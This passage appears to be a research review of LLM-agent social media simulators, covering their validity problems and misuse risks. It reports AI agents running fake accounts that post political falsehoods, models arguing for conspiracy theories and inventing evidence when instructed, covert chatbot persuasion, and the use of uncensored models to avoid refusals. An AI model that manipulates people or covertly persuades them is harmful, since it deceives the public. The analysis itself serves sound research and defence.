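- Two agents that strongly favoured something scored 4.8, while two that strongly opposed it scored only 2.6, although both pairs shared a view.
- Instructing agents to hold a firm stance raised agreement between opponents by 0.20, when it should have lowered it.
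- Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most.

The researchers ran six tests on nine models. Five models passed the basic test of shared views, and seven passed the test of openness. No more than one model passed any of the four more detailed tests. All nine had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

The judging model may also have caused some of the failures. Two agents that both dislike taxes will say many negative things, and a judge could mistake this for disagreement between them. The agents were compared with predictions from psychological theories, not with people who had the same conversations, and real people might not pass every test either. Still, the results for agents told to be firm are a warning for simulations of persuasion, because an agent prompted to be stubborn may become more agreeable in conversation.

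### How a few sentences can divide a network

Larooij and Törnberg suggested that the basic structure of social media might explain the political segregation in their simulation. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) used the same simulator in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* to examine another possible cause, the wording of the personas.

The personas came from answers to an American election survey. Respondents had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100, and the program turned ratings of 90 or more into "You love" and ratings of 10 or less into "You hate". A single rating of 90 for journalists produced an agent that was told in every prompt that it loved journalists, although the respondent had not been asked how much the subject mattered to them.

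The researchers first removed statements about what the agents loved and hated, then their party membership, then their vote in 2020. The agents still had a general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of the problems they considered most important. The main simulations had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, with ten runs for each condition.

Agents with complete personas formed almost no links across party lines. Removing both their party membership and what they loved and hated produced the largest change, and cross-party links then approached the levels on Twitter. For comparison, 21.5% of links among American state legislators crossed party lines. Removing the same information only from the public biographies that other agents could see had little effect, so the division came mainly from what each agent was told about itself.

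This weakens the argument that the platform's structure explains the segregation in the earlier simulation. Deleting a few sentences from the personas removed most of the division, even though the platform stayed the same. The results were similar with other language models and with a chronological feed.

No version of the persona was realistic in every respect. Before the simulation, agents with complete personas exaggerated the difference between their feelings towards the two parties by 15 points on the 100-point scale. Removing the loves and hates corrected this, but the agents still formed almost no links with opponents. Once the network became more realistic, the agents felt less strongly about the parties than the survey respondents did. Michailidis and colleagues also warn that their Twitter figures come from legislators and people who follow politicians, not from ordinary users.

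Other simulations err in the opposite direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that agents often converge towards consensus instead of sustaining the conflict social media is known for. Agents can evidently be too divided when their personas stress party loyalty and too agreeable when they don't. Researchers could mistake either result for a finding about social media.

### Predicting what a change will do

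The most useful test of a simulator for anyone who wants to reduce misinformation is whether it predicts the effect of a change. Li, Wertz and colleagues simulated adding news posts to a feed, and the effect was close to that found in a field experiment with people.

This is encouraging, but the human experiment had already taken place. The comparison also left out the study's most striking result, the large effect of moving news to the top of the feed, so a simulator that is right about added posts may still be wrong about which measure works best.

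The researchers also excluded the 1,165 of their 15,000 agents that never did anything. If each of the five conditions began with 3,000 agents, as seems likely from the totals, they removed 553 from the unchanged feed and between 122 and 173 from each of the others. The extra news apparently prompted some otherwise silent agents to act. Excluding silent agents therefore makes the unchanged feed look more engaging than it was and understates the effect of the news. It also leaves out the silent readers who are common on real platforms.

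Simulated agents match people less well on persuasion. Al Ali and colleagues ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different Big Five personalities to see which rhetorical strategies worked. The interactions followed the patterns that theory predicts, but the agents' beliefs moved further than people's do. Such a simulator might help a researcher choose which strategies to test on people, but it would overestimate how many minds a campaign would change.

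### Starting from real accounts

One remedy is to copy the agents' starting characteristics from real users. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) took the political allegiances, activity levels and typical toxicity of 100 agents from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election, then simulated 21 days of discussion. They used two uncensored Llama models, two starting networks and two kinds of feed, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

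The researchers first compared how often supporters of each of four political coalitions replied to their own side in the simulation and in the real data. With the smaller model and the default feed, the typical correlation between the two was 0.85. Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each coalition, so it must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. About 91% of the correlations were not significant. The researchers also copied the coalitions' sizes from the data, which may explain part of the match, because an agent that replies at random will more often reach a member of a large coalition.

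Replies between coalitions matched less well, with median correlations between 0.17 and 0.4. For toxicity, about 97% of the correlations were not significant, and the agents' tone varied less than real users' tone. These tests are too small to prove that the agents were unlike people, but they give little reason to trust the agents. Composta and colleagues suggest that longer runs and more realistic starting networks might help, but consider such simulations far from ready to predict real interactions.

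They also compared the agents' opinions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an older formula in which people move towards their neighbours' opinions while keeping some of their original view. Opinions drifted towards neutral in both, but the agents' opinions changed in sudden steps. On civil rights, one coalition of agents moved to full approval while the others stayed where they were, whereas the formula moved several coalitions gradually towards neutral. The researchers did not compare either version with changes in real people's opinions, so agreement between the two would not have shown that either was right.

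An agent given a user's starting point may not go on to behave like that user. Fine-tuning the agent on the user's past replies changes its behaviour more directly, and this worked better for Münker and colleagues, at least in English.

### Different wording, different models

Running a simulation many times shows how much its results vary by chance, but not whether they depend on an arbitrary choice that is the same in every run. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

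The researchers gave every agent essentially the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but wrote it either as ordinary prose or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose. The format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

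Each condition had 30 runs. A researcher who tried only the prose version could have reported a high rate of cooperation with great statistical confidence. Neither thousands more runs nor testing several formats on DeepSeek alone would have revealed the problem.

Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents who disagreed about whether to regulate AI. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how much agents remembered, or how likely they were to be active, made no significant difference. Starting with a slightly more divided network raised the share from 46.2% to 54.2%, from just under half of interactions to just over half.

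Outcomes that change with the network need a different interpretation from outcomes that change with the prompt's format. Real people in a more divided network may talk less to opponents, so changing the network should affect the outcome, and the researcher can say in which networks the conclusion holds. Replacing prose with a list in the prompt does not change the situation being simulated, so if it reverses the outcome, the conclusion applies to the prompt rather than to that situation.

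No study can test every choice, so Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. A simulation used only to illustrate a possibility needs a few checks on the prompt, the model and the random variation between runs. One meant to explain why something happens needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most. Michailidis and colleagues add that researchers should vary whatever their conclusion is about. If they attribute a result to the platform, they should keep the personas the same and change the platform.

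### Comparison with simple rules

Another check is to compare generative agents with a simulator that has no language model. *POSIM* (2026) uses a rule-based baseline that draws each agent's actions at random, in proportion to how often each kind of action occurred in the past. If such a baseline matches the real data as well as generative agents do, the agents' match is no evidence that their reasoning is realistic. S³ had this problem, since a formula without emotions reproduced the spread of news about as well as agents with emotions did.

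*SocioVerse2* (2026) replaced the rules in ten established models with a language model. The outcomes differed from those of the original models no more than repeated runs of the originals differed from one another. So language models can replace the rules without changing these outcomes, but the rules, which need less computing, would have been enough. Giving the agents richer context changed how fast events unfolded but not how they ended.

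Generative agents are more useful where the content of messages matters, and a simulator can use them only there. Another *SocioVerse2* simulation uses language models for influential users and classical opinion formulas for 700 ordinary ones. The program scores the stance of each influential user's message and feeds the score into the formulas. This saves money and makes the ordinary users' reactions easy to inspect, but those reactions then depend on the formulas and the accuracy of the scoring.

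### The case for imperfect simulators

The main argument for simulation is that the alternatives are slow, expensive and sometimes harmful. A simulator can compare several measures under identical conditions before anyone tries them on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues note that field experiments need participants, software and often the cooperation of platforms, which increasingly restrict access. They also cite a study of marketing research in which language-model agents reproduced 76% of experimental findings. They present simulation as a way to choose which measures to test on people, and not as a replacement for those tests.

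Critics doubt that most simulators are good enough even to explain social behaviour. In their review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg argue that generative agents promise more realism but revive old concerns about whether such models rest on evidence. An earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, questioned whether the field could become rigorous enough to contribute to social theory. Drawing on their work, *GABM Validity* argues more specifically that researchers often improvise validation and test things that have little to do with the simulation's final outcome. For instance, a study of cascades might ask raters whether individual posts sound human.

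Ye and colleagues answer the objection that all research is sensitive to its methods. They agree that it is, but say that other fields have developed standard ways to measure that sensitivity and that simulations with language models need their own. They also accept that a robust simulation may still be weaker evidence than a study of people. An agent could be wrong about people in the same way under every prompt and on every model.

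Using simulators only to choose which measures to test reduces the risk from their errors but does not remove it. A human experiment will expose a useless measure that did well in simulation, but a good measure that did poorly will not be tested, so the mistake may never be found. This is likely to happen with accuracy reminders, which have little to correct in agents. Researchers could estimate how often it happens by including a few measures that did poorly in simulation in each human experiment, and by publishing the simulator's predictions before they collect the results.

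## Misuse and misreading of the simulators

The same simulator could help a health agency choose which corrections to try on people and a propagandist choose which lies to post. Someone could also connect its agents to real accounts and run them as fake users. Even without bad intentions, officials or researchers may cause harm by basing a policy, or a claim about a social group, on results that don't hold for people.

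These harms depend in different ways on whether the agents respond as people do. A simulator is useful for choosing messages only if they do, but a fake account only has to look human. Misreading the results does the most damage when the agents respond differently from people and nobody has noticed.

### Choosing messages and audiences

Anyone who wants to manipulate people can already post several versions of a message and see which one spreads. Testing them in a simulator is quicker, and it avoids exposing accounts to moderators or leaving posts that investigators can find later. However, the attacker doesn't see how real people react.

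*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how good this exchange is. It tested whether a language model persuades better when it knows whom it is talking to. It aimed to improve assistants that give personal advice, not to study propaganda. Ten models tried to influence simulated clients in nearly 700 situations, including debates from r/ChangeMyView, requests for psychological help and everyday favours such as a lift to the airport. Each client had a profile describing its personality and way of speaking, which the persuader normally could not see. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the clients and also scored the persuasion on a nine-point scale. When the persuaders could read the profiles before a debate, their scores rose by 18.24% on average, or roughly 0.9 points. Inaccurate profiles made little difference.

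An attacker with a real person's profile would probably gain less, because Choi and colleagues found that a profile predicts an agent's beliefs far better than it predicts a real person's.

Han, Du and colleagues also had five people debate one of the persuaders, then repeated the debates with simulated clients based on profiles the five had written of themselves. Average scores were similar between the two sets of debates, but persuasion scores correlated at only 0.45. That correlation is uncertain because there were only five participants.

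A rough calculation shows what such a correlation would be worth. Suppose a propagandist has ten messages that move opinion by 2 points on average on a 100-point scale, and their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the propagandist uses the message that scores best in a test, its expected effect is

2 + 1.54 × r

where r is the correlation between the test scores and the true effects, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten usually lies above the average. A perfect test would give 3.54 points, a useless one 2 points, and a simulator with r = 0.45 about 2.7 points.

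Live tests are imperfect too, because individual reactions vary. If the standard deviation of those reactions is 20 points, a live test reaches r = 0.45 with about 100 people per message and r = 0.85 with about 1,000. In this example the simulator replaces a live test on 1,000 people in total, which is a modest benefit to anyone who already has an audience. It would be more useful to an attacker who wants to change beliefs, because a platform shows clicks and re-shares but not whether people changed their minds.

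Attackers can also use defensive research to rehearse attacks. In an early example, *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulated malicious comments under trending topics to find ways of limiting the damage. It built 1,000 agents from the anonymised posts of real users and ran ten topics for up to 16 simulated hours each. Attackers made up 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the participants and tried to undermine trust in society, provoke other users or spread rumours.

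On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average mood was 0.653 without attackers, 0.614 when attackers made up 10% of participants, and 0.610 when they made up half. These differences are small compared with the variation between topics, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. A language model that filtered out malicious comments reduced the harm in most cases.

*TrendSim* warns that attackers could use the simulator to adapt to such defences. It also concludes that agents' comments can be harder to detect than a human attacker's, but its figures don't support this. The average concealment score was 0.518 for the agents and 0.516 for the one human expert recruited.

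### From simulated users to fake accounts

A generative agent already reads a feed, chooses an action and writes in a consistent voice, which is most of what a fake user has to do. A fake user does not have to react as the person in its persona would, so the flaws that make a simulator bad at predicting human behaviour do little to prevent its agents from being used as fake users.

Companies and governments have shown interest in such systems. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents indicated that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to mine social media profiles and produce content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". The documents may exaggerate what the product can do.

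The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, published in September 2026, into AI agents that ran thousands of fake accounts. Investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. These organisations adapted Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Their agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials said that these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

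One of the firms, IntelEye in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. If that is true, the project shows how easily an experiment can move outside a controlled setting, since the accounts commented on a real platform during a political dispute.

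Little is known about the effect of these campaigns. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement but were not very successful. He has a reason to play down their influence, but he also said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and only about 1,000 worked. Getting and keeping accounts may be a greater obstacle than writing convincing posts, and a published simulator does not help anyone get or keep accounts.

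Evidence from other campaigns is mixed. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting a supposed expert institute, and judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* estimates that China and Russia each had 5,000 to 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase, and that neither was widely using AI agents to create new ones. The count covers only accounts that the company could identify on X, so it could miss agents that pass as ordinary users. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

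### How persuasive AI is with real people

Three large experiments help to answer that question, although all of them studied conversations with a chatbot, not fake accounts posting in a feed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who could choose the issues and research them in advance. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising money for charity.

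Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the model says. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also signed up for a study, and their original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most people give a stranger's political comment.

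Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether such persuasion favours the truth. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model that had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

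| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The model could spread a false belief about as well as it could correct one, until the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. That instruction cut the harm by roughly two thirds and left the corrections about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting their context, which fact-checkers would find hard to flag.

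In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments for the theory, it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and about 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The first two only just missed the usual threshold, so promoting a conspiracy theory may increase sharing somewhat. But sharing clearly rose less than belief, which the three models had increased by between 16 and 23 points.

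A simulator would probably miss the gap between what people believe and what they share, because agents' willingness to share follows their beliefs much more closely than people's does. An attacker who tested a campaign on agents would expect a much larger cascade than people would produce.

In both studies, the researchers arranged the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 people used it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

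The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a small effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among users who encountered the arguments, the covert effect was only about a fifth of the open one. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

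The same study ran a small test of targeting. Before the covert persuasion began, the researchers replayed each user's earlier conversations through the persuasive chatbot to see how often it would have mentioned basic income. The replay predicted exposure fairly well. The third of users with the most predicted mentions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. An attacker with a similar tool could therefore have predicted which users were likely to see the message, but not which of them it would persuade.

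These findings suggest that manipulation by conversation is powerful but hard to arrange. Many simulators leave out this difficulty because their agents read every post they are shown. The danger could still grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### When an agent's label becomes a claim about people

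*TrendSim* also examined which users were most susceptible to malicious comments. It sorted its agents by interest, such as sport, technology or entertainment, and found that those interested in social issues were affected most and those interested in entertainment least. The paper says the first result "aligns with our intuition".

That agreement is weak support, because the language model may have picked up the same intuition in training, whether or not it is true. The researchers checked whether the agents acted consistently with their profiles, mainly by having language models score them, but this can't show that real users with those interests would react the same way. In this experiment, "susceptible" referred to a drop in an agent's mood and its confidence in society, not to belief in a false claim.

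The details of a simulation result tend to disappear when people shorten it to a label. A difference between personas in one model can be reported as "people interested in social issues are susceptible", and then used as a reason to monitor those people more closely or dismiss what they say. Articles repeating the claim may enter the training data of later models, whose agents would then appear to confirm it.

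Simulated groups also look more distinct than real ones because agents vary too little. Suppose that people in a group labeled "susceptible" believe a false claim more strongly than people in another group, by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that beliefs within each group have a standard deviation of 20. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one from the "susceptible" group will be the stronger believer about 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If a simulator reproduces the 3-point difference exactly but gives its agents a standard deviation of only 4, the figure rises to about 70%, making a slight tendency look like a characteristic of the group.

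Human data give little support to the usual labels for who is susceptible. Costello and colleagues found no reliable association between how far the language model shifted people's beliefs and their age, race, religiosity or political views. People who trusted AI more shifted further, whether the model argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and frequent users of AI shifted less. Women shifted somewhat further than men, but mainly when the model argued against a conspiracy theory. Calling women "more susceptible" on this basis would be misleading, because the difference mostly reflects a greater readiness to accept corrections.

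Reassuring results can also lead to mistaken policies. *MOSAIC*'s agents shared little false news even without fact-checking, and a platform that took this as a forecast might conclude that it doesn't need fact-checkers. Experiments with people carry a similar risk. A prediction of a biased chatbot's effect on an election would be far off if it were based on the 21-point effect of a single open conversation, even though the experiment was sound.

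### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to run a simulator without connecting it to a real platform, so that its agents can post only to one another. This prevents accidents, and it would have kept IntelEye's agents out of a real election debate. But it doesn't stop someone from copying a successful message out of the simulation or connecting published code to real accounts.

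Isolation also prevents researchers from comparing their agents with live reactions. They must use old data or recruit people to a private platform, as Velez and colleagues did. Recruiting people this way is expensive and changes the behaviour the researchers want to study. Participants in the Velez study were paid for at least ten conversations a week and knew that they might encounter persuasive material.

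Researchers can make the messages less dangerous by using fictional claims, such as a scandal in an invented town, because propagandists have little use for arguments about a place that doesn't exist. But nobody has a lifelong loyalty to an invented party, so these experiments leave out much of what makes real misinformation persuasive. Researchers also can't compare the results with existing data on how real rumours spread.

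Researchers could publish their methods and overall results first, share the code with other researchers on request, and withhold the most effective messages and any personas based on real people. These personas need particular care because a detailed imitation of an identifiable person could help someone deceive that person, and removing the name may not hide their identity.

However, outsiders need details to find mistakes. Readers can see the reversed subtraction in Qasmi and colleagues' formula only because the formula was published, and the tests of wording and models that Ye and colleagues recommend require access to prompts. Secrecy could therefore reduce the risk of deliberate misuse while making it more likely that people act on a false result. Withholding a simulator's basic code probably protects little, since attackers already have capable open models. Withholding personas and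 tested messages gives more protection and interferes less with outside checks.

Model refusals can work, but developers apply them unevenly. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 complied in about 21% of conversations, while the other three complied in 88% to 97%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The standard GPT-4o had also complied in 97%, about as often as the version without safeguards. An attacker can choose a model that complies or modify an open one.

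Refusals can be a greater nuisance to researchers, as they were in Nasim and Fay's experiment. Some therefore use uncensored models and give up the safeguard.

Ethics review exists mainly to protect human participants, so a study in which every user is simulated may never go before a review board. Such a study could still harm the people whose posts became personas, the groups it describes and the targets of any later campaign. A useful review would consider them too, though it would add some delay and paperwork to studies that are mostly harmless.

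Ethical precautions limit what researchers can learn from experiments with people. Costello and colleagues corrected the model's false claims at the end of each session, and in the first experiment this left participants' belief about 6 points below where it had started. The correction protected participants, but because of it nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. For similar reasons, participants wrote mock posts, so the study measured what they said they would share rather than what they shared.

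Stating what a result does not show takes almost no effort. Olejnik and colleagues include such a statement, but people who quote a striking figure can easily leave out a general disclaimer. It helps to include the limit in the finding itself. For example, "GPT-4o-mini agents with rural personas judged fewer of these claims correctly" is much harder to misuse than "rural people are more susceptible to misinformation", though it is also less quotable.
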